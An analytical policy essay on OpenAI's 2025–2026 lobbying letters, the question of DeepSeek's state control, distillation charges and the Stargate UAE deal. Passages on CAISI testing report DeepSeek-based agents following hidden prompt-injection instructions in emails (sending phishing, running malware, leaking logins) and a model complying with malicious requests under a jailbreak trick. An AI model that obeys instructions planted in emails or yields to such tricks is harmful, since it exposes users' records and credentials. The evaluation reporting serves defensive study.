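Lehane's claim that the race would be "effectively over" without fair use conflicts with a rule he gave eight pages earlier, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, halving the resources loses only about 30% of what multiplying them by ten would gain. Losing copyrighted data might hurt more than this suggests, because books and journalism are probably better training material than the average web page, but it is hard to see how it could end the race. thezvi made a similar objection and called the claim "patently absurd", although he thought OpenAI's position on fair use was defensible.

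In January OpenAI had been much milder about copyright. It had asked that AI be able to learn from public information "just like humans do", and complained that developers in other countries ignored intellectual property. By March, Lehane was calling fair use "a matter of national security", and he described copyright as the one area in which he was updating the Blueprint. DeepSeek had released R1 in the meantime, but a court had also ruled for the publisher Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal AI startup. Meyer thought the ruling might set a precedent, so OpenAI would have had reason to worry about it even without DeepSeek.

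Lehane's requests were modest. He wanted the government to resist foreign copyright rules, assess how much data American firms could get, open up more government data and weigh in on lawsuits where it saw principles at risk. In those lawsuits, officials could only try to persuade the judges. The four factors American copyright law lists for deciding whether a use is fair include the effect on the market for the original work, but not competition with China. Alexander Doria, whom thezvi quotes, argued that OpenAI's newer models compete directly with writers and journalists, which makes it harder for the company to win on the market factor.

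Lehane's argument that strict rules would achieve little depends most on China. He wrote that Chinese developers probably have the same data already and are unlikely to respect Western copyright, so strict rules would hurt American labs and gain creators almost nothing. He may be right about creators' control over their work, but not about their income, because a newspaper that sold OpenAI a licence would be better off even if DeepSeek paid nothing. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, proposed licensing agreements in its own submission, according to Just Security.

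### Paying for infrastructure

Lehane supported several kinds of government aid for data centres, including a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and commitments to buy computing power. The private money awaiting investment had grown from $175 billion in January to "hundreds of billions" in March. He again warned that it would go to CCP-backed projects if the United States was slow.

He also gave a reason for the subsidies that would apply even if China had no AI industry. Data centres are expensive, he wrote, "particularly for newcomers seeking to compete against established hyperscalers with vast resources". Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's founders had the same problem in 2017, when they couldn't match Google's spending.

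The rivalry is a better argument for faster permits. Lehane wrote that a power line can take ten years or more to complete, and China has been building power stations much faster than the United States. He proposed a law as ambitious as the 1956 act that created the interstate highways, to speed up approvals for power lines, fibre and gas pipelines. thezvi liked this proposal if it only sped up approvals. He thought the tax incentives and credit support were an unnecessary handout, because private investors would build data centres anyway once the government removed the obstacles. He made an exception for chip factories, which he thought the government would have to pay for.

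Lehane also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it have certain orders filled first, to get turbines and transformers for data centres. This would help OpenAI without costing the Treasury much. But the supply of transformers is limited, so a town or a hospital might have to wait longer for one.

### Faster government purchasing

Lehane complained that federal agencies were hardly using AI while China was pursuing ambitious targets for its administration, security services and military. The main security review for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the commercial world. He suggested faster approval for companies whose models met certain criteria, such as ranking in the top 20 on a recognised test, and temporary waivers so that agencies could try new tools on real data. He also wanted the government to fund custom models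 trained on classified material.

If the reviews add nothing, they waste public money whatever China does. Competition with China makes speed more valuable for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which might one day use these tools against their Chinese counterparts. That competition matters much less to an office that processes farm loans. Fear of Chinese hackers is also a reason to finish a security review before giving a new product real government data.

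The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in its submission that agencies in a hurry could waste money on "snake oil". According to Just Security, it wanted an independent body to oversee AI in national security work. Such a body would have helped enforce Lehane's principle that governments shouldn't use AI to amass power.

### The case against the letter and the case for it

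The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called OpenAI's strategy "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it used trade to increase the power of the state. The group thought OpenAI wanted to become a national champion that Washington would promote and protect. It also argued that the requests contradicted Lehane's own principles. He had promised free competition and freedom for developers, but he wanted to exclude Chinese competitors and keep developers from using Chinese tools. He had also complained of "layers of laws and bureaucracy" while proposing more of both for foreign AI.

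Lehane could reply that his principle was free and *fair* competition, and that a state-subsidised company doesn't compete fairly. This reply works only if the Chinese state subsidised DeepSeek, which the Internet Governance Project denied. He has no equally good reply about users, since a developer in Berlin who prefers R1 doesn't become freer when the local cloud company has to remove it. The group was also right that Lehane had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download, and its app, which runs on servers in China.

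According to thezvi, John Pressman made the best case for the letter. The administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there, so it is hard to blame OpenAI for a patriotic answer. Its requests were also fairly typical. Just Security found concern about China in nearly every submission it compared, and Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027. Some of the proposals would benefit people with no stake in OpenAI. New power lines also serve homes and factories, and any developer could use digitised public records, though thezvi noted that this includes Chinese developers.

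Pressman's defence explains the letter's tone better than it supports the letter's reasoning. Companies that stand to gain from the same policies will tend to ask for them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the policies are right. Google also wanted preemption and fair use, and The Decoder found that it didn't mention DeepSeek, so a company could evidently make at least two of OpenAI's five requests without citing DeepSeek.

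### What the White House adopted

The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Judging by the text in the AGORA database of AI policy (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), OpenAI got much of what it wanted on permits and government adoption of AI, but less on its other requests.

The plan does not preempt state laws, and Lehane had conceded in a footnote that only Congress could. The White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

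The administration had already dropped the three-tier system in May, when the Commerce Department rescinded the diffusion rule. The department also issued guidance that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, amounted to a ban on anyone, American or foreign, using Huawei's newest Ascend chips. That was close to the ban on Huawei chips that Lehane had requested. The Action Plan then offered American chips, models and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Lehane had asked countries to commit to democratic principles, but the administration's main condition was that they side with America and meet its security requirements.

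The plan includes no general ban on Chinese models. It instructs a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to check them for back doors, censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions. It also calls for building the domestic AI computing stack on American products. Within the United States, this would serve part of the purpose of Lehane's data centre ban.

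The plan doesn't mention copyright, but Trump raised it at the launch. Complete Music Update (2025) reported him saying that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book, and that "China's not doing it". TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is ‘Not Do-able’ for AI Companies to Pay* records similar remarks. OpenAI now had the president's support for its argument, but the law had not changed.

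On infrastructure, the White House adopted quicker environmental reviews and offered federal land for data centres and their power plants. It cited China's rapid grid expansion, as OpenAI had, but didn't include the loans and purchase commitments for data centres that Lehane had supported. It also told agencies to give frontier models to every employee who could benefit from them. It added a new condition that the government would buy only from developers whose models were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", which gives officials some influence over the models' output.

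Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the plan read "like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms". Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that it would bring growth and opportunity to "everyone, everywhere". Other companies had asked for much the same things as OpenAI, and Trump had wanted fewer rules for AI since his first week in office, so neither reaction shows that OpenAI's letter caused any part of the plan.

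### The electricity gap

In a June paper of energy ideas, OpenAI (2025) proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve" inspired by the country's Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again on 27 October, this time mainly about electricity. He warned of an "electron gap" with China, writing that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States had added 51. He wanted a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. By comparison, OpenAI's whole Stargate programme of data centres was a commitment to 10 gigawatts.

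Like the nuclear figures that OpenAI cited in 2024, these cover capacity that China has already built. But the comparison exaggerates China's advantage in AI. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which produce much less electricity over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear plants. China also has four times as many people as the US and a huge manufacturing sector, so only a small part of the new supply would go to data centres. Lehane also wrote that China accounted for more than half of global growth and that the US contributed "51 GW, or 12%". The 12% is the American figure as a percentage of China's, although his wording makes it look like a share of the world total.

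American data centres would need more power even if China built nothing. Lehane reported that orders for critical equipment often took more than two years to arrive, and that one power line in the Midwest had taken 13 years to complete. China's example shows that a country can build much faster, but not who should pay, and Lehane was now asking for more government support than before. He wanted to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would benefit OpenAI directly. He also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and copper, where he thought China was distorting the market. The case for helping these manufacturers is better, since China's conduct is why private investors might stay away.

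In the October letter, Lehane wrote about fuelling "American AI dominance" and didn't use the phrase "democratic AI". Trump had used the word "dominance" in his January order.

He did renew the request for preemption, now for companies that worked voluntarily with CAISI. That December, Trump tried to go further without Congress by ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) confirms that these efforts had not produced a statute by 29 November 2026.

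Lawmakers who want to override state laws have meanwhile offered AI companies less favorable terms. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that by November, Trahan wanted states to keep any law more protective than the federal one. In September, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that Senate negotiators would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. The Senate proposal is much closer to the licensing Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 than to the voluntary partnership Lehane offered in 2025.

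## Whether DeepSeek was state-controlled

Altman first responded publicly to DeepSeek's R1 on 27 January 2025, a week after its release. He called it "an impressive model", especially for the price, and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". About six weeks later, Lehane told the White House that DeepSeek was "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available".

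Lehane concluded that DeepSeek's users were giving up "their privacy and security". He argued that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand and that the company uses the data to train more capable systems "for the CCP's use". He cited no evidence of a subsidy or of state control. One sentence earlier he had been more careful, writing only that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. "State-controlled" is a stronger claim because it means the state already controls the company.

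A state can control a company in at least four senses. It can own the company. Officials can direct the company's daily work, choosing which models it trains and when it releases them. They can have the legal power to make it do something specific, such as hand over a customer's chats. Or they can have political influence, so that managers try to please the party without being ordered to. A company can be state-controlled in one sense but not another, and the danger to users depends heavily on which senses apply.

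### Ownership and subsidy

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). The House select committee on China investigated the company and reported in April 2025 that High-Flyer's initial funding came to $420 million, that a partnership owned 99% of DeepSeek, and that Liang held the majority of the partnership. Few official bodies in Washington were more hostile to DeepSeek than this committee, so its finding that Liang was in control is especially credible.

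The evidence for a subsidy was thin. The committee noted that DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, but its account of the company's ownership doesn't mention any sum that DeepSeek received. A firm there may well get cheap premises or a tax break. But Lehane asked for tax credits, loans and purchase commitments for American data centres in the same letter, so that kind of help can't be what makes a company's AI authoritarian. The committee also pointed out that Liang had studied under a researcher who worked on drone swarms. Plenty of American AI researchers studied under professors with Pentagon grants, but that doesn't mean the Pentagon controls their employers.

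The Chinese state became a shareholder in 2026. DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time that June, taking in about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion (roughly $59 billion). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang was the largest backer, with about 20 billion yuan of his own, which would let him keep steering the company. There had been speculation that a state semiconductor fund known as the Big Fund would lead the round. A different state fund, set up to invest in AI, received about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to the company records in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The other outside investors held 8.52% through a shared partnership. Tencent, the private company behind WeChat, had a third of that partnership, so its indirect stake was about ten times the AI fund's.

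A second funding round that autumn attracted bigger state investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says they included some of China's "most powerful state-backed institutions". The new investors' partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, contributed about 7.7% of the money. If its share of the partnership matches its contribution, it owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek. Outside investors from both rounds, including private ones, would hold only about a quarter of the company.

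A small stake can give a state more influence than its size suggests. In 2021 a Chinese state entity bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a seat on the subsidiary's board. The state's shares in DeepSeek could give officials similar influence if they came with similar rights, but none of these accounts of the two rounds mentions such rights. The 2026 investments also can't support Lehane's claim, because he made it in March 2025.

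### Who runs the company

Liang seems to run DeepSeek himself. Jiang cites an unnamed source who said that, at an online meeting in May 2026, Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI and said DeepSeek was only interested in making its models more intelligent. Founders often talk like this when they are raising money. The 20 billion yuan he spent is better evidence, because he probably wouldn't have spent so much if officials were already making the decisions.

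There are signs of state interference, though. At about the time Lehane sent his letter, journalists reported that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports to stop them from travelling abroad freely, and that provincial officials were screening potential investors. If the reports are accurate, the staff were under a serious restriction, which suggests that officials saw the employees' knowledge as a national asset. Aschenbrenner wanted guarded buildings and security clearances at American labs for much the same reason. But restricting researchers' travel doesn't show that the state told them what to build.

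The closest thing to an instruction came later, when the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. The training repeatedly ran into technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Officials could evidently get DeepSeek to attempt something against its commercial interest, but they apparently couldn't or didn't want to make it persist when the attempt failed. That looks like pressure on a private company and falls well short of day-to-day direction.

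### What Chinese law can require

Lehane's claims about the law were much better supported. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' information in China. The House committee found that this information included chat histories, device details and the way users type. All of this was public by March 2025.

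That February, after several countries had restricted the app, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to such worries by saying that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. This is not very reassuring, because the concern is about what Chinese law allows.

American agencies can also force companies to hand over data, sometimes under an order that forbids the company to tell the customer. The main difference is that an American company can challenge the government in court. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would unlock a dead gunman's iPhone and fought the FBI in open court, and the FBI eventually dropped the case. DeepSeek would have no independent court to go to. The Chinese state's power to compel it is therefore greater and harder for outsiders to observe. But the state has this power over every company in China, and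 it would be odd to call all of them state-controlled.

The law doesn't support Lehane's further claim that DeepSeek uses people's data to train systems for the party. DeepSeek may well train on its customers' chats, as OpenAI does with many of its own. But Lehane gave no evidence that the party had asked for such systems or was receiving them.

### Political influence and censorship

On 17 February 2025, Liang attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and Chinese technology executives, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The invitation shows that the party thought DeepSeek was important, but it is little evidence that the state controlled the company. Altman had similarly stood beside Trump at the White House four weeks earlier to announce the Stargate data centres.

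DeepSeek's models are better evidence of influence. In September 2025 CAISI, the federal testing centre, compared three of them with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the Chinese models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low, however. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 followed the party's line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

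The House committee had cited a far higher figure, that DeepSeek altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive topics. The two results probably measure different things, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre is suppressing an answer without repeating a false story about it.

Chinese rules require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" and avoid inciting subversion, so a company that wants to serve the Chinese public has to censor. NIST reports that when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. This suggests that Moonshot was mainly trying to comply with the rules at home. DeepSeek's lower rate of censorship in English suggests the same about DeepSeek, but CAISI also called its R1-0528, an update of R1, the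 most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have been more cautious than it needed to be, as one would expect of a company that wants to please the party.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Lehane had written that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft, which he took to reflect the party's view of American IP rights. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training. The party censors what Chinese citizens can read about Tiananmen, but it has no obvious reason to want a chatbot that teaches them identity fraud.

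The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced CAISI's results as proof that "American AI dominates", so the testers' superiors clearly had a preferred result. Reassuringly, CAISI has since published a comparison less favourable to American models. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

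### One hospital, two ways of using DeepSeek

If a doctor pastes a patient's history into DeepSeek's app to get a summary before an operation, the history goes to servers in China, where security agencies can demand it. The House committee cited research which found that the app sent much of its data without proper encryption, so other people might intercept the history on the way. Researchers had also found code in DeepSeek's web login page that linked to China Mobile, though the committee acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data went there. The hospital can't fix any of these problems. If the hospital is American, the doctor has probably also broken health privacy law, as she would have by using the ordinary consumer version of ChatGPT.

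The app also leaves DeepSeek in control of the model. The company could change it overnight, filter its answers or give particular users worse ones, and the hospital would struggle to notice. Lehane's warning that the party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models applies most clearly to the app.

Now suppose the hospital downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that people who do this can keep control of their data. DeepSeek would not have the patient's history to give to a Chinese agency, and it couldn't alter the hospital's copy of the model. Lehane compared the risk of building on DeepSeek's models to the risk with Huawei. But a telephone network usually depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working without further contact with DeepSeek.

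The hospital would still have whatever DeepSeek had trained into the model. Ticong notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the censorship appears to be part of the model. The censorship would hardly affect a summary of someone's heart disease, though it could affect an answer about organ transplants in China. The hospital could test for a deliberately hidden flaw but might miss one that appears only after a rare phrase.

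A more likely problem is that someone with no connection to China hijacks the model. If the hospital lets it read incoming email and act on it, an attacker could send a message with hidden instructions to forward patient records. In CAISI's simulations, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow such malicious instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. The patient's history could therefore leak from the hospital's own servers to any competent criminal, not to Beijing in particular. The hospital could avoid most of this danger by letting the model summarise records but giving it no access to email or the internet.

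Lehane listed DeepSeek's being "freely available" among the reasons its users lose their privacy. That is plausible only for the app, since a free app encourages people to send their data to China. Free weights let people run the model without sending their data there.

### The distillation charge

OpenAI made a different accusation in January 2025, when it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs, so DeepSeek broke them if it did this. But any private company has a motive to copy a better product, so the accusation doesn't help to show that the state controlled DeepSeek.

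OpenAI gave the House committee more detail that spring. It said DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also said R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models. The committee concluded that DeepSeek had very likely used distillation, and added that DeepSeek staff had bought dozens of accounts under aliases. The committee had met American AI companies before reaching this conclusion, so it was partly repeating what OpenAI and its competitors had told it.

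On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the committee an update. According to the Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the memo, OpenAI wrote of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected new methods of evading its defences. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* also quotes OpenAI's claims that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written code to collect the models' outputs automatically. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters. Mahmood, a policy researcher, cites the memo in his testimony to the committee that April. In its title, OpenAI referred to the "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", presenting a complaint about customers breaking the terms of service as part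 of the contest between political systems.

DeepSeek has offered an innocent explanation for some of this. In a disclosure quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately including such material in the last phase of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek also told Nature's reviewers of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

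ChatGPT answers found on the web could well explain why R1 sounds like ChatGPT, but not why employees would disguise their accounts. OpenAI's strongest evidence is therefore its record of who used its service and how, which outsiders can't check. According to Mahmood, Google, Anthropic and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies. This makes OpenAI's accusation more believable, although all four compete with those companies. DeepSeek probably did some distillation, but how much it gained is unknown.

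In an April 2026 White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation could produce models that seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. CAISI found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were secret, it was about eight months behind the leaders. Such a gap could be a sign of distillation, but a lab that had copied nothing could also produce one by reporting the tests it did best on.

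Some evidence also suggests that DeepSeek's engineers did good work of their own. The company claimed to have trained its model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which were made to comply with American export controls. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) could not confirm the number but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would make the reported efficiency possible on that hardware. It found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls. The House committee cited an estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips of four types, many of them restricted by then. Chinese companies could legally buy three of those types at some point, so the total doesn't show how many DeepSeek obtained illegally.

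Critics of OpenAI found the accusation hypocritical because the company had trained its own models on other people's books and journalism without asking. OpenAI's best reply is that DeepSeek's employees had to accept OpenAI's terms to get an account, while anyone can read a public web page without signing a contract. That difference is real, but it doesn't clearly put OpenAI in the better position, because copyright protects newspaper articles but generally doesn't, under American law, protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. OpenAI's complaint about copied answers is therefore mostly that DeepSeek broke a contract.

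Lehane had also defended training on copyrighted works as a "freedom to learn". If training on a reporter's articles counts as learning, it is hard to see why training on ChatGPT's replies counts as stealing. OpenAI could say that DeepSeek used the replies to build a direct competitor, but newspapers say the same about ChatGPT's use of their articles. DeepSeek would still be at fault if it broke OpenAI's terms and hid its identity, but OpenAI's own position on training makes it difficult for the company to present the copying as distinctively authoritarian.

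### Anthropic's description of the same model

Anthropic sent the White House its own proposals on 6 March 2025, a week before Lehane did. It was at least as alarmed about R1, but mainly because of what the model would do. Anthropic reported that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking clearly meant harm. It wanted the government to test AI models for national security risks and to tighten controls on the chips that Chinese labs could buy.

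This argument doesn't depend on who controls DeepSeek, because a model that gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it comes from an independent company or a university. Other researchers can also check whether R1 gives such help by asking it similar questions, but they can't check what officials say to Liang in private. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek too, and it would benefit if Chinese labs had fewer chips, so its proposals need the same scrutiny as OpenAI's.

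In an essay that January, Amodei had written that he didn't see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seemed like "smart, curious researchers", but that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government". He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China because of what that government might do with powerful AI. "Beholden" fits the evidence much better than "state-controlled", because it can describe a private company that had its own aims but couldn't safely refuse its government. Amodei thought even this degree of government influence was reason enough for strict export controls.

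### The senses in which Lehane was right

In March 2025 the evidence showed that the Chinese state had legal power over DeepSeek and considerable political influence on its models' answers, but not that it owned the company. The state-backed investors who arrived in 2026 appear to hold small minority stakes. The reports about passports and Huawei chips make it plausible that officials gave DeepSeek some direction, but they describe occasional pressure on a company that Liang still ran.

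Lehane could have called DeepSeek a private company that the Chinese state could compel, which would have been enough to justify keeping government secrets and medical records out of its app. But that description fits every other Chinese AI company, and it would have made R1 weaker evidence for his larger argument. He had presented the model as a gauge of America's competition with "a CCP determined to become the global leader by 2030". If a hedge fund manager decided to build R1 and paid for it, its success shows how good Chinese engineers are but is much weaker evidence of what the party can achieve.

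## Selling democratic AI to other governments

In his March 2025 letter, Lehane warned that Beijing would coerce countries that needed AI tools and infrastructure money into adopting systems like DeepSeek's. Eight weeks later OpenAI made those countries its own offer, OpenAI for Countries. The programme shows what "democratic AI" means in practice, because OpenAI had to decide which governments could have it.

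### What OpenAI offered and what it wanted back

OpenAI proposed to help each country build secure data centres on its own territory, so that sensitive data could stay there. Citizens would get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. OpenAI and the country would both pay into a fund for local startups. In return, the country would invest in Stargate, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI wanted ten such projects in the first phase and would coordinate them with the US government.

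A health ministry that signed up could run a chatbot on patient records without sending them to a data center in Texas. But it would have much less control over the model than over the data. OpenAI said in a security statement later that month that nobody would get access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It also said it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it, since some might be too dangerous for certain locations. A government that wanted full control of its AI would do better to download an open-weight model, though that model would probably be weaker.

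Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called the extent of the customisation a big question for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems. Lehane again presented this as a choice between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*, although the first country to sign was an autocracy.

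### Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover ten square miles and have five gigawatts of capacity, making it the largest outside the United States. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster there, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's American sites.

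G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* lists Nvidia as the chip supplier, Cisco as the network security provider, and SoftBank as another partner. G42 would also pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. OpenAI would therefore get a very large data centre without having to find the money to build it, a problem it had faced in Washington since 2024.

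The US government made the project possible by agreeing to allow the chip exports. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments promised strict measures to keep chips and computing access from reaching anyone not entitled to them. They would check customers' identities and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. According to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate in the United States in exchange for Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology.

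### G42 and China

Those ties had worried Congress for some time. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the foreign firms on it. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) alleges that G42 had relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both on US blacklists, and that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was affiliated with companies that supported China's military. Gallagher also said that dealings with G42 exposed OpenAI, Microsoft and Dell to theft directed by the Chinese Communist Party.

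G42 denied having connections to the Chinese government or its military industry. Its *Statement on the New York Times article* acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese companies but said that since 2022 G42's strategy had been to avoid them in advanced technology. The next month, G42 sold Chinese holdings. Gallagher welcomed the sale, adding that there was "no such thing as a private company in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, but a July letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) raised concerns about G42's links to China and the transfer of American AI technology to the Emirates.

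A more serious allegation emerged in October 2025, after OpenAI had signed. The Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. The report relied on two sources, according to Middle East Eye. Even if they were right, G42 may have changed course afterwards, as it says it did. But if the technology was American, the allegation would have been a reason to keep the UAE out of the top tier of Lehane's export scheme.

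The chairman of G42, which was building OpenAI's data centre, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. He is the UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother and the head of the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund. Lehane had called DeepSeek "state-controlled", but that description fits G42 far better, because DeepSeek's majority owner was a hedge fund manager.

### Testing the UAE against OpenAI's three principles

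The UAE fails the test of **a free market with fair competition** for its largest AI contracts. American cloud companies can compete for space on the campus, but Sheikh Tahnoon's company builds it. In November 2026 Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to bring its models to Emirati government, business and schools. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed on the same day to supply AI for investment analysis to Mubadala, another of Abu Dhabi's sovereign investors. The published account of the five-year agreement doesn't call it exclusive, so a startup in Dubai could seek the same business, but it would have to compete with a company run by the head of national security for contracts with state-owned customers.

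**Freedom for developers and users to direct the tools.** The UAE meets this principle for most everyday work, but not on subjects its law forbids. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI would keep offering ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE but restrict content that Emirati law prohibits and tell users when it had done so. OpenAI's March letter allowed "technical standards" to limit users' freedom, but a law against discussing a subject is not a technical standard.

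OpenAI and G42 were also working on a separate version for the UAE government, fine-tuned for the local Arabic dialect and possibly with restrictions on content. One person who had worked on it told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI published its rules on adapting ChatGPT to different countries the same day. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promised that localisation could change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts", and that ChatGPT would disclose any legally required omission and the reason for it.

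Those promises would rule out a royalist ChatGPT for the public. But OpenAI made them for products it provides directly to consumers, so they may not cover the version Albergotti described, which is for officials. Disclosure is still an improvement on DeepSeek's models, which repeat some of the party's claims as fact. Readers who can see that part of an answer was removed for legal reasons can at least look for it elsewhere.

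The Emirati government violates the principle that governments should not use AI to amass power and control citizens, but outsiders can't test whether OpenAI's models contribute to this. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political rights, ranks the UAE among the worst in the world. According to Computer Weekly's summary of its findings, the country has no elections or independent judiciary and uses surveillance to repress free expression. The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* adds that the state already uses AI surveillance and facial recognition databases.

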